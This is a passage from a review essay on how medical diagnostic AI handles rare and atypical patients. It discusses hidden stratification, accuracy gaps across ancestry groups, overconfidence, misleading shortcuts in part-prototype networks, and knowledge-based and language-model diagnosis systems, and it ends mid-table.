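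The larger drop, from 68% to 49%, occurred on diseases in the training set, at a Barcelona hospital that had supplied training images. The Barcelona photographs varied more in quality and in how the lesions looked. The 23-point fall is therefore good evidence that a tidy benchmark overstates accuracy in ordinary practice, but it doesn't measure how accuracy changes when a disease is new.

These networks date from 2019 and newer ones are better in many respects, but *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) found a similar weakness in classifiers built on four recent pathology networks. "Atypical" here means a type of breast lesion, not an unusual patient. On slides from a second hospital, the overall AUC for three broad classes hardly changed, at 0.82 to 0.86. The F1 score for atypical lesions, which is high only if a classifier finds most of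 them and raises few false alarms, was only 0.40 to 0.43 on the original slides. It collapsed at the second hospital, so checking only the overall AUC would have missed the problem.

### Trained diseases with an unusual appearance

Algorithms in the 2019 contest were also less accurate on atypical patients. Melanomas are usually brown, and the top 25 algorithms correctly labelled 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of those without pigment. They labelled 27% of the unpigmented melanomas as basal cell carcinoma. For moles, accuracy fell from 83% with pigment to 35% without. These losses are as large as the drop in accuracy between the two hospitals' images, even though every contestant had trained on the disease.

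Crust is unusual on a mole, and the algorithms were right about only 35% of crusted moles, compared with 82% of the others. But they were more accurate on melanomas with crust (83%) than on those without it (70%). An unusual feature seems to reduce accuracy most when it makes a lesion look like a different disease.

The source of an image could affect how it was classified, just as a feature of the lesion could. On images from one Vienna source, the top 25 algorithms correctly labelled 99% of moles and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think such differences reflect how many moles and melanomas each source contributed. This source probably contributed very few melanomas, so the exact accuracy on them means little. Still, a melanoma in a collection made up mostly of moles is atypical, and no one would notice this by looking at the lesion.

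*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies failures that stay hidden because a diagnostic label covers several kinds of patient. Its clearest example is an ordinary network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so those cases largely determined the overall AUC.

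The network had probably learned to detect the drain. It performed worst on patients with an untreated collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which can be fatal, while patients with a drain were already being treated. A prototype averaged from these cases would have the same fault, because most of the pneumothorax patients in this collection have drains.

Accuracy can drop seriously on atypical cases even when it is very high overall. One network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of those it missed (roughly 4 of 12). These numbers are small, but doctors would most want help with subtle fractures.

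The number of training cases that resemble a patient is only a partial guide to the risk of error. In a collection of limb X-rays, metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the network detected these cases best, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.91 overall. Worn joints appeared in 43% of the abnormal cases, but the AUC for them was 0.76. Metal is easy to see, whereas the signs of wear are subtle and the training labels often omitted them.

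To find such failures, someone has to divide the patients into the right groups. A specialist can label the subgroups in advance or look through the network's errors for a pattern, as a radiologist did with the chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried automatically clustering the embeddings of patients with the same label and looking for a cluster with many errors. This worked well for pneumothorax, where only 17% of the patients in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On the limb X-rays, however, the clusters hardly differed in how many implants or worn joints they contained.

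Clustering has the same limitation as the unfamiliarity scores because it can separate only patients whom the embedding already places apart. The hospital's records may not help either. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information that developers have about each patient, such as age or sex.

### Faces from other parts of the world

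GestaltMatcher provides the most direct evidence about a true exemplar system. Facial features vary with ancestry as well as disease. For example, upward-slanting eyes are common in healthy Asian people but can be a sign of a genetic disorder in other populations. A patient from a population with few photographs in the database is therefore likely to be atypical in the sense used here, even if doctors in their own country would consider their face typical of the disorder.

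Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2024), in *GestaltMatcher Database*, tested the system on 882 photographs of patients with 275 disorders, all represented in the training data. Of the patients in the database whose ancestry was known, 67% were European, 19% Asian and 7% African. Although African patients were a small share, the system ranked the right disorder first for 62.1% of their photographs, compared with 55.5% of the European ones. But the European photographs covered many more disorders, including some very rare ones that are harder to match.

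The comparison is fairer when both groups have the same disorders.

| Groups compared | Shared disorders | Photographs | Right disorder ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| African and European | 6 | 14 and 32 | 64.3% and 81.3% |
| Asian and European | 36 | 83 and 139 | 57.8% and 64.8% |
| Other and European | 20 | 53 and 115 | 81.1% and 69.6% |

Most people would expect the 17-point gap for African patients, but it comes from 14 photographs, and three more correct matches would have reversed it. The "other" group, which includes Latin American patients, did better than the European one. These figures suggest that accuracy is lower for African and Asian patients, but they don't establish how much lower.

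An experiment by Lesmann and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it changed the training data and kept the test photographs the same. They started with about 3,140 photographs of European patients and added about 1,570 more, either of other Europeans or of people from elsewhere, keeping the mix of disorders the same. Averaged over 13 ancestry groups, top-1 accuracy was 49.7% with the all-European training set and 66.9% with the mixed one. Accuracy for patients from sub-Saharan Africa rose from 28.9% to 54.2%.

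This average gives every group equal weight, though some groups had only four or five test photographs. When the non-European groups are weighted by their number of photographs, their accuracy still rises substantially, from about 48% to 64%. Accuracy on European patients fell 3.8 points, from 56.2% to 52.4%. The abstract says the improvement came without a loss for European patients, while the body of the paper calls the loss marginal. This loss is within the variation between runs, but it would be unsurprising if a system trained on fewer European photographs did slightly worse on European faces.

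The researchers also added non-European patients to the gallery without changing the network. Accuracy clearly rose for non-European patients and did not change for Europeans. This supports the case for improving the resemblance, since an ordinary classifier has no gallery to add to. The network had trained on every disorder in this experiment, so the result shows that new cases can help with atypical patients, but not how much they would help with a disease the network had not trained on.

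Lesmann and colleagues cite a study in which European clinicians had a similar difficulty, failing to recognise the facial signs of genetic disorders in patients of African ancestry. A clinician who checks the system's answer may therefore be least reliable with the same patients as the system.

### When patients with one disorder do not resemble each other

Adding cases helps only if people with the disorder look alike. The review *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* notes that some disorders of brain development have no consistent facial appearance. In *Comprehensive Assessment of the KDM2B‐Associated Neurodevelopmental Disorder and the 12q24.31 Microdeletion Syndrome*, the one patient with a certain type of variant did not group with any of the others, and the researchers left that patient out of the rest of the facial analysis. Leaving the patient out is reasonable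 when describing a typical face, but the published similarity figures therefore don't cover the most unusual patient.

*Two novel cases with PIGQ-CDG* tested GestaltMatcher on four people with a very rare disorder. The researchers added their seven photographs to 7,459 others covering 449 disorders and checked how highly the four ranked as matches for one another. The best rank was 43rd, so a clinician who looked through the thirty closest photographs would not have found another patient with the disorder. However, the most frequent matches had disorders from the same clinical family, so the list could still have pointed a geneticist towards the right group of genes.

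For variable disorders, a prototype should do worse than stored cases, and the August 2026 comparison hints at this. Among patients who had several photographs and a disorder included in training, Hustinx and colleagues found that switching from the nearest case to the centroid moved the right disorder up the list for 40.1% and down for 24.6%. The centroid can therefore be better overall but worse for a large minority. They did not check whether those patients looked unlike the average for their disorder, though that is the obvious thing to suspect. When they also added the nearest case back as part of the mixture and averaged each patient's own photographs, the share of patients whose right disorder moved down fell to 5.4%.

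A developer could also store several prototypes for each disease, one for each typical form. *T-DuMpRa* (2026) does this with medical images to preserve differences between subtypes of a disease or between imaging devices. Hustinx and colleagues suggest something similar for faces once larger databases exist. This seems unlikely to help with a disorder that has six known patients, since each form might have only one or two. It also wouldn't help someone with two genetic disorders, whose face may combine features of both. In the August 2026 test, every patient was assumed to have one disorder, so the test didn't measure accuracy for people with two.

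### Whether stated confidence falls with accuracy

Lower accuracy would be less dangerous if the system reported lower confidence for the patients it was likely to get wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks and a language model do this. Their atypicality score, a(x) = −maxₖ log P(x | k), is high when even the best-fitting class fits the input badly. To compute it for an ordinary network, they assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its centroid in the embedding, and that all the clouds have the same shape. The score is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid, plus a constant, so it ranks patients the same way as that unfamiliarity score.

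The main finding is that the network's confidence does not fall far enough on atypical inputs. At the same stated confidence, it was less accurate on atypical inputs than on typical ones, and so more overconfident. Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a program gives 90% confidence for each of 1,000 patients, and is right about 760 of the 800 typical patients (95%) and 140 of the 200 atypical ones (70%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, but its confidence is 20 points too high for the atypical patients.

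The researchers measured the gap between confidence and accuracy by sorting predictions into ten confidence bands, comparing average confidence with accuracy in each band, and averaging the differences. For one large image network, the average gap was 2.9 percentage points for the most typical fifth of the images and 8.4 points for the most atypical fifth. The pattern was broadly the same when they measured atypicality by the average distance to the five nearest training cases, as an exemplar system might.

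They also proved a version of the result for a simple two-class model. If there is enough training data and the classes overlap heavily, the model is overconfident on average, and more so for inputs farther from the centre of the data. The effect is larger when there are fewer training cases for each measured feature. Intuitively, the model multiplies the features by weights estimated from limited data, so an error in the weights has a larger effect on a patient with extreme values. This is worrying for rare diseases, which have few training cases, although the proof covers only this simple model.

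The main finding comes from non-medical data: images of everyday objects, animals and places, and texts that included film reviews and news stories. The study's only medical data were the clinical skin photographs of Fitzpatrick17k, which it used to test a correction for the problem.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number to make the probabilities less extreme. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that atypical inputs needed a larger number, so they made the adjustment depend on atypicality and added a separate correction for each class:

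log P_new(k | x) = φ(a(x)) · log P(k | x) + Sₖ + constant

Here φ is a simple curve that the method fits to labelled cases, and Sₖ tends to raise the probability of rare classes. On the most atypical fifth of cases, the large image network had an average gap of 3.7 points with temperature scaling and 2.6 points with the new method.

On the skin photographs, the new method was 69% accurate for the skin-tone group where it did worst, higher than the 63% the usual correction reached for the group where it did best. This is encouraging because the method did not need to know anyone's skin tone. But the test grouped patients by skin tone, not by how typical they were, so the claim that medical classifiers are more overconfident about atypical patients is still mostly an inference from photographs of objects.

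Prediction sets had a similar problem. The researchers designed the sets to contain the right answer for 95% of everyday images. The sets met this target overall but fell short for the most atypical images, as in the earlier invented example with 50 atypical patients. Setting separate thresholds by atypicality and confidence reduced the shortfall. But with one of the two methods they tried, the average set grew from 4.2 labels to 9.1, which in a clinic would mean more diseases to rule out.

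Both remedies depend on an atypicality score that is high for patients unlike the training cases. The score will be low for a patient whose disease was not in the training set but looks like one that was, and it can also miss problems with the image itself. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that small differences in how a machine takes an image can reduce accuracy without triggering a distance-based alarm.

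In *ProtoMedX*, the program chooses a class, then compares each of the patient's clinical features with the average for that class and flags any that differ by more than about half. A doctor can then judge whether the unusual feature matters. But because the program makes the comparison with the class it has chosen, a patient who closely resembles the average of the wrong class would have no flags.

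## Whether the machine's resemblance is clinical resemblance

A resemblance between two patients supports a shared diagnosis only if it comes from the disease. An embedding may place them close together because the same laboratory prepared their slides, the same scanner took their images or both photographs include a ruler. No clinician would accept these as grounds for a diagnosis, but the distance is a single number and doesn't show why two patients are close.

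### Neighbours from the same hospital

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested for this problem with a true exemplar rule. They took ten networks that turn pathology slides into embeddings and gave them 2,000 small patches of tissue, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 nearest others, then computed

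R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

with both counts summed over all patches. A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the medical centre does. Only one of the ten networks managed this, with a value of 1.2. One network scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the version it was meant to improve on. This was also a fairly easy test, because each cancer came from a different organ. Two diseases of the same organ would probably be harder to separate from the effects of the laboratory.

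When the nearest-neighbour rule chose the wrong cancer, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch by chance. The actual share was higher for every network, and over 95% among the closest neighbours for the worst one. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and the networks had picked up the stain along with the disease.

Using a centroid would not solve this. If all the stored cases of a rare disease come from one specialist hospital, their average keeps whatever that hospital's images have in common. The classifier would then rate other patients at that hospital as more similar to the rare disease cases than they should be, and patients who have the disease but go elsewhere as less similar.

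Newer kinds of classifier have similar problems. *Beyond Classification* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, image borders and background textures among the irrelevant cues that medical networks may exploit. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, was among the concepts a model that handles both text and images relied on most to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Like the chest drains in the collapsed-lung study, such wires show that a doctor already suspected illness. Neither paper is about a prototype or exemplar system.

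### How a part-prototype network reaches its answer

One response is to build a classifier that shows people which features it matched, so that they can reject a bad match. Part-prototype networks do this for images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original one, ProtoPNet, and demonstrated it on photographs of 200 bird species. The network learns typical parts, such as the head of a particular sparrow. Each prototype covers only part of an image, unlike the centroids in earlier sections, which are class averages. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training image of the same class.

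To classify a new image, the network divides it into a 7 × 7 grid and computes an embedding for each of the 49 patches. It compares every patch with every learned part, of which the bird network had ten per species. The similarity score for a part p is

s(p) = max log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)], with the maximum taken over the patches z

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Only the best-matching patch counts. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on a part showing that species' head and 1.447 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The formula gives these scores for squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

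The network then adds up the weighted scores for each class. At the start of training, each part has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, and a later stage adjusts these weights. Suppose a skin network has two learned parts for melanoma and two for moles. A new lesion scores 3 and 2 on the melanoma parts, and 1 and 0.5 on the mole parts. With the starting weights, melanoma gets 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 and mole gets 1.5 − 0.5 × 5 = −1. A softmax converts these totals into a 99.5% probability of melanoma.

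Finally, to explain its classification, the program highlights the matched region of the new image and shows the training patch beside it, with the similarity score and the weight. These are the numbers the network added up, which is an advantage over heat maps that a separate program computes afterwards to explain an ordinary network.

Training requires only a diagnosis for each image, not marks showing where the disease is. It rewards the network when some patch of each image lies close to a prototypical part of the correct class and far from those of other classes. If a ruler appears mostly in photographs of one disease, a patch showing the ruler meets both conditions.

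The user also can't tell from a match between two patches whether colour, shape or texture produced it, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models.

### When the displayed match misleads

For the display to work as an explanation, patches that the network scores as similar should look similar to a person, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) reports exceptions in both directions. The researchers altered bird photographs too slightly for a person to see, after which a learned part showing a bird's head matched a bird's stomach with a high score. The network still named the right species. The researchers designed the changes to have this effect, so the test shows that such a mismatch is possible but not that it is common.

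Their other test is closer to what could happen in a hospital. They trained networks on a collection in which the photographs of half the species were heavily compressed, as might happen when images come from several sources. They then gave the networks compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs, which look almost identical. Without the compression, the similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy dropped. The networks had been using traces of compression to recognise species, but the display highlighted parts of birds. A highlighted patch contains both feathers and compression traces, so the user cannot tell which mattered.

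Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that these networks are useful, and they found that some changes to training made them more robust but less accurate. They think the problem is more serious in medicine because people notice a bad match much more easily between birds than between medical images.

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes a more extreme mismatch, in which a classifier identified bird species with 85% accuracy while displaying parts of cars as its reasons. Baniecki and Biecek had deliberately altered the network, so ordinary training would not be expected to produce this. But it shows that good accuracy is no evidence that the displayed parts make sense. They also altered a skin-cancer network so that its displayed parts concealed why its answer had changed. Car parts are obviously irrelevant to identifying a bird, but an equally irrelevant patch of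 skin or breast tissue could easily pass for a valid reason.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, assembled 22 measures for judging part-prototype networks and applied them to photographs of birds, other animals and cars. They consider such networks not yet reliable enough to assist with decisions, citing earlier studies in which people struggled to predict a network's answer from its explanation.

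### Comparing the parts with what radiologists look for

In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) checked whether the parts that prototype networks learn from mammograms correspond to anything a radiologist would look for. They trained three part-prototype networks, including ProtoPNet, on a public collection of 3,103 images labelled with the location and type of each abnormality. The networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, with AUCs of 75% to 79% compared with 76% to 80%.

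But most of the learned parts had no clear connection with disease. The researchers counted a part as relevant if at least one of its ten best-matching training patches contained the centre of a marked abnormality. Only 28% to 36% of the parts passed this lenient test. Others showed normal tissue, the edge of the image or the black background, and some of these still had weight in the diagnosis.

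The relevant parts were often hard to interpret too. In the network that did best at separating masses from calcifications (calcium deposits), on average fewer than four of a relevant part's ten best patches showed the same one of the two. The parts also covered only 10% to 25% of the 132 detailed kinds of abnormality in the collection. A patient with one of the missing kinds would have to match a part that represents something else.

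The study also measured how well the matched region of a new image overlapped the marked abnormality. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

Intersection over union is 1 when two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Two boxes of equal size that share 40% of their area score 40 / (100 + 100 − 40), or 0.25. The average was between 0.04 and 0.07 for the learned part that counted most towards the correct diagnosis. Taking all the active parts together raised it to between 0.18 and 0.28, but two of the networks used 400 parts, far more than a radiologist could look through.

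The low scores partly reflect how the researchers drew the regions. They gave every match a square 130 pixels wide, so a perfectly placed match on a square abnormality half as wide would score only 0.25. An ordinary network built to point out suspicious regions scored 0.05 on the same images. The relevance figures are more convincing evidence of a problem because they depend less on the size of the abnormality.

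*Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports a better average overlap of 0.25 with boxes that physicians drew on mammograms and images of colorectal polyps. The standard deviation was 0.29. Since overlap can't be negative, a spread that large means the matches varied a great deal, and probably that many barely touched the right region. The average is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust the match for a particular patient.

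The thesis *HUMAN-ALIGNED DEEP LEARNING* (Carloni, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It includes a radiologist's assessment of ProtoPNet on breast masses and concludes that the network's explanations agreed with the radiologist's view. An expert can recognise a sensible match that a box-based measure would score badly, but may also find a good reason for a match that the network made for a bad reason.

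### Finding and removing a misleading cue

Defenders of part-prototype networks can accept much of this evidence and still argue that a network is easier to repair when its faults are visible. The best medical support for this argument comes from *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023). PIP-Net is a part-prototype network that trains on two altered copies of each image and learns to recognise the same part in both. Most of its final weights are zero and none are negative, so each part can only add evidence for a class. If it finds no relevant part, every class scores zero and the program can give no answer.

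The researchers trained PIP-Net on skin photographs in which about half of the benign lesions had a coloured calibration chart beside them and none of the malignant ones did. Its overall accuracy of 94.1% did not reveal a problem, but when they pasted charts into malignant images, accuracy on those images fell from 67% to 9%. They then identified 43 learned parts that corresponded to charts and set their weights to zero. Accuracy on the altered malignant images rose to 66%, while accuracy on the full, unaltered test set fell only to 93.5%.

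Nauta and colleagues knew about the charts in advance, so this tested whether they could remove a misleading cue more than whether they could find one. They found a less obvious cue by looking through the parts that PIP-Net had learned for hip fractures. Of the 42 parts that counted towards a fracture, 20 appeared only in one type of X-ray view, which hospital staff take in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Many immobile patients have a broken hip, so PIP-Net had learned to use the view itself as evidence of a fracture. With these parts disabled, PIP-Net gave no answer for about half of the images with that view, which is inconvenient but better than diagnosing a fracture from the type of view.

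People without medical or technical training can also do some of this work. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species and asked 31 people recruited online to remove the learned parts that responded to the squares. Participants removed about 81 parts each in an average of 34 minutes, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The method keeps the embedding and the learned parts fixed and finds the sets of final weights that fit the training data almost equally well. When someone rejects a part, the program switches to a set of weights that doesn't use it, or warns that no such set exists.

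The researchers then used the method on a skin-lesion network with 21 parts, ten of which either missed the lesion or duplicated another part. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned that the network needed the tenth, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Donnelly and colleagues present the warning as a strength of the method, and it is useful, but more than 12 points of accuracy depended on a part that looked irrelevant to the people inspecting it. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the part reflected a real sign of disease, because the test images came from the same collection and probably shared its quirks.

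This kind of repair works when the cue is a visible object with learned parts of its own. File compression and tissue staining affect every patch of an image, including the ones that show disease, so there is no separate part to remove.

### Telling the network what each part should mean

Developers can also label clinical features in the training images, so that each learned part has a definite meaning from the start. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested networks of this kind on artificial images of lung nodules, for which the correct answers are known exactly. Each nodule has six features, such as roundness, size and how spiky its outline is. To explain its answer, the network shows a training image for each feature. In two such networks, the image's value for the feature was within one point of the correct value, on a five-point scale, 86% to 100% of the time.

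A match on a named feature is much more useful to a clinician than a match on an unnamed patch, because anyone can check a claim like "this outline is as spiky as that one". However, the study didn't train the same networks without feature labels, so it can't show how much the labels helped. One network's heat maps also mostly followed the general outline of the nodule, whichever feature they were supposed to explain.

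The test also included a rule that made a round nodule less suspicious if it had no internal structure and more suspicious if it had some. The networks learned this rule correctly only for nodules without internal structure, although most of them scored above 99% overall with the largest training set. Atypical patients can pose the same difficulty when a familiar sign means something different in an unusual setting.

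Specialists have to label the features in real images, which Nauta and colleagues call expensive and often unfeasible. Labelling would be even harder for a rare disease that few specialists have seen.

### How a cue can make an atypical patient look familiar

Misleading cues are especially dangerous for atypical patients because they can cancel the warning that the patient is unusual. Suppose a network like PIP-Net gives no diagnosis when every score is below 1. A melanoma without pigment matches its learned parts poorly, scoring 0.4 for melanoma and 0.3 for mole, so the program refers the patient to a clinician. If someone photographs the same lesion next to a calibration chart, and a learned part for charts adds 5 to the score for mole, the program answers "mole" with a score of 5.3, even though the lesion itself still matches the learned parts poorly.

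A clinician might notice on the display that the program has highlighted a chart. Ink at the edge of the lesion would be easier to miss. If the cue is a laboratory's stain, the display matches highlighted tissue to a patch of tissue of the same colour, which can seem to justify the wrong diagnosis. A later section discusses whether clinicians recognise such explanations as misleading.

Marks on an image can mislead a network even when its training images had none. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained ordinary networks on skin images without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on 478 images that had these marks. When they compared each image with a copy that had the marks edited out, they found that some marks made the network more confident, possibly because they resembled patterns it had learned to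 associate with a diagnosis. As a result, plain confidence was little better than guessing at identifying the marked images, with AUROCs between 49% and 56%. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre did better, at 72% to 77%.

However, the distance predicted poorly whether the diagnosis was right, with AUROCs of 52% to 62%, compared with 62% to 66% for confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore suggest refusing any image that fails either check, although this turns away more patients. A program using both checks might still accept the image of the melanoma with the calibration chart. That network had charts in its training data, so the chart could both raise the program's confidence and bring the image closer to the training cases.

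Editing an image, as both research groups did, is a more direct test. If the diagnosis changes when a ruler is removed, the ruler contributed to it. But developers have to suspect a cue before they can remove it, and they can't edit out a hospital's staining as easily. With an exemplar system, they could instead leave out the stored cases from the patient's own hospital and see whether the diagnosis changes, though for a rare disease those may be the only cases there are.

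## Whether systems that reason do better on rare and atypical patients

A program that works from a list of findings and a written description of each disease never sees an image, so a ruler or a laboratory's stain can't mislead it. The evidence that such a program also copes better with unusual patients is weaker than advocates of causal reasoning suggest.

### When a disease model describes the typical patient

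Ada DX, a research prototype from Ada Health, is a knowledge-based system. Doctors write a model of each disease from the medical literature, and the program estimates the probability of each diagnosis from the patient's findings and how common the disease is. It also makes a second list, ranked by "fit", which ignores how common a disease is, so rare diseases have a better chance of appearing near the top.

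Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, tested Ada DX on the records of 93 patients from a clinic for rare inflammatory diseases in Hannover. The program ranked the right disease as most probable for 83 patients (89%) when it had everything in the record up to the visit at which doctors made the diagnosis. When it had only the first documented visit, the right disease was among the five best fits for 31 patients (33%).

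At the time of diagnosis, the program failed on seven of the 12 patients with more than one confirmed disease, but on only three of the other 81. It had to name all of a patient's confirmed diagnoses to count as correct, and in three of the seven cases it named some of them. This result counts against the argument that a causal disease model can combine diseases freely. A program can do that only if its developers build it to consider combinations, and Ronicke and colleagues list this as a target for improvement.

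The patients in the other three missed cases were atypical. They had very uncommon symptoms, lacked very common ones, or had the disease in an unusual part of the body, at an unusual age or with an unusual time course. Their findings matched the disease model poorly, so the program gave the right disease a low probability at every visit.

A disease model can encode the typical patient much as a prototype does. Suppose 90% of patients with a disease have fever, rash and joint pain, and the other 10% have a form with none of these findings. A doctor writing the model would correctly record each finding as present in 90% of patients. A program that treats the findings as independent then calculates that 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of patients, or one in 1,000, have none of them. The true figure is one in ten, so the program counts the absence of all three against the diagnosis 100 times too heavily. An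 exemplar system that has stored a single patient with this form might do better. The developers could fix the model by describing the two forms separately, but only if they know that both exist.

Even a perfect model would make some misses of this kind. If another disease explains a patient's findings better, it is usually the right diagnosis, so a program that weighs the evidence properly will be wrong about the exceptions.

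The 89% is also a generous figure. When the study began, the program had no model for 12 of the 42 diseases in it, and the developers added those models because patients in the study had the diseases. The records often included the test results that had confirmed the diagnosis, and the person who entered the findings could know the diagnosis. Several of the researchers worked for Ada Health. Ronicke and colleagues warn readers to be cautious about the accuracy results for most of these reasons. They also didn't count the atypical patients whom the program diagnosed correctly, so the three misses aren't enough to calculate an error rate.

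### Causal features in a new hospital

Other researchers have studied whether a classifier works better in a new place if it uses only the causes of what it predicts. The idea is that causes should have the same effects everywhere, whereas a correlation, such as the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs, depends on local practice.

Methods that restrict a model to features with a stable relationship to the outcome have had disappointing results. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Nastl and Hardt, and concludes that ordinary training often beats these methods on realistic benchmarks. It gives two reasons. The available data usually can't show which features are stable, and a model restricted to stable features may not predict very well.

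Restricting a classifier to causes is especially awkward in diagnosis, which works backwards from effects to causes. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with skin cancer, where the causes include inherited predisposition and sun exposure, and the appearance of a mole is an effect. A classifier restricted to causes might work equally well in every hospital, but dermatologists wouldn't want it because it would have to ignore the mole.

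Some symptoms may be stable enough to keep. In the same example, mole colour differs between populations with different skin tones, but a second symptom might not. A model that included the second symptom would then be both stable and more accurate. The developers would need to know which symptoms are stable, or find out from patients at the new hospital.

Even a symptom that a disease causes at the same rate everywhere can mislead an ordinary classifier. Suppose a disease causes a symptom in 80% of the people who have it, and 10% of other people have the symptom too. In a general clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, 8 of every 1,000 patients have both the disease and the symptom, and 99 have the symptom without the disease. About 7% of patients with the symptom therefore have the disease. In a specialist clinic where 20% have the disease, the figures are 160 and 80, so 67% of patients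 with the symptom have the disease. A classifier that learned one of these percentages would be badly wrong in the other clinic.

A causal disease model stores the 80% and the 10%, so its developers need only update how common the disease is. The poor record of classifiers restricted to causes is therefore not evidence against the symptom-based kind of model that Richens and colleagues used. That kind of model has a different weakness, which is that the 80% may also change from one population to another, as it would for mole colour.

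Kostin and colleagues also worked out how many diagnosed patients from the new hospital the developers would need in order to choose between candidate models. If there are M candidates, and the best has an average error lower than the next by Δ, the number needed is roughly

n ≈ log M / Δ

up to a constant. Halving the gap doubles the number of patients, and with far fewer than this no method can reliably pick the best candidate. Causal knowledge is thus most useful when the two hospitals differ greatly, because the wrong candidate then does noticeably worse. The proof covers linear regression, which predicts a quantity and not a diagnosis, but the difficulty it describes would presumably be worse for rare diseases. A new hospital may have only two or three patients to choose with.

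### Whether language models reason

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Because its training text includes a great deal of medicine, it can suggest diseases for which nobody has given it a stored case or written a disease model. Recent "reasoning models" also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Developers and sceptics disagree about whether language models reason about patients or match them to familiar descriptions. Developers point to the models' explanations and the diagnoses they lead to. Sceptics reply that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, cite research in which models did worse on medical multiple-choice questions once the familiar options were changed or removed. A test of accuracy can show whether the models do well on unusual patients, but it can't settle the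 dispute.

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino et al., 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4 was given written descriptions of 25 patients with common diseases. Two physicians had sorted the patients into four grades by how atypical they were. GPT-4's first five suggestions included the right disease for 67% of the least atypical patients, 44% and 25% of those in the next two grades, and 17% of the most atypical. Each grade had between four and nine patients, and the diseases differed from grade to grade, so some of the decline may reflect harder diseases. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, so these results don't show how well current models would do. The design is still good, but most later studies have not copied it.

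### DeepRare: a language model with tools and stored cases

DeepRare combines a language model with medical databases, older diagnostic programs and a gallery of 67,795 stored cases. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. *Nature* published the study under the same title in February 2026, with tests covering 2,919 diseases. The main version uses DeepSeek-V3, which newer language models have superseded.

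The program first translates the doctor's notes into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities. It embeds each phrase and chooses the term with the closest embedding, but discards the phrase if no term is close enough. This step could discard an unusual finding, although the language model also receives the original notes.

DeepRare then searches the web and medical databases for evidence and collects suggestions from two older programs and a language model. It is partly an exemplar system, because it also searches a gallery of stored patients for similar cases, much as GestaltMatcher does with faces. It embeds the patient's list of findings, takes the 50 stored patients with the closest embeddings, reorders them with a second network, and uses a language model to judge whether each one probably has the same disease.

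DeepSeek-V3 uses all this to draw up a list of likely diseases. If the patient's genes have been sequenced, a program called Exomiser ranks the genetic variants and DeepSeek-V3 revises the list. DeepRare then looks up each proposed disease and has the language model judge whether it fits the patient. If the model rejects every disease, DeepRare starts again with a wider search, and it repeats this until the model accepts at least one. DeepRare therefore has no way of concluding that the patient's disease is unknown.

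Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with other systems on seven public collections of patients with rare diseases, using only lists of findings.

| System | How it works | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
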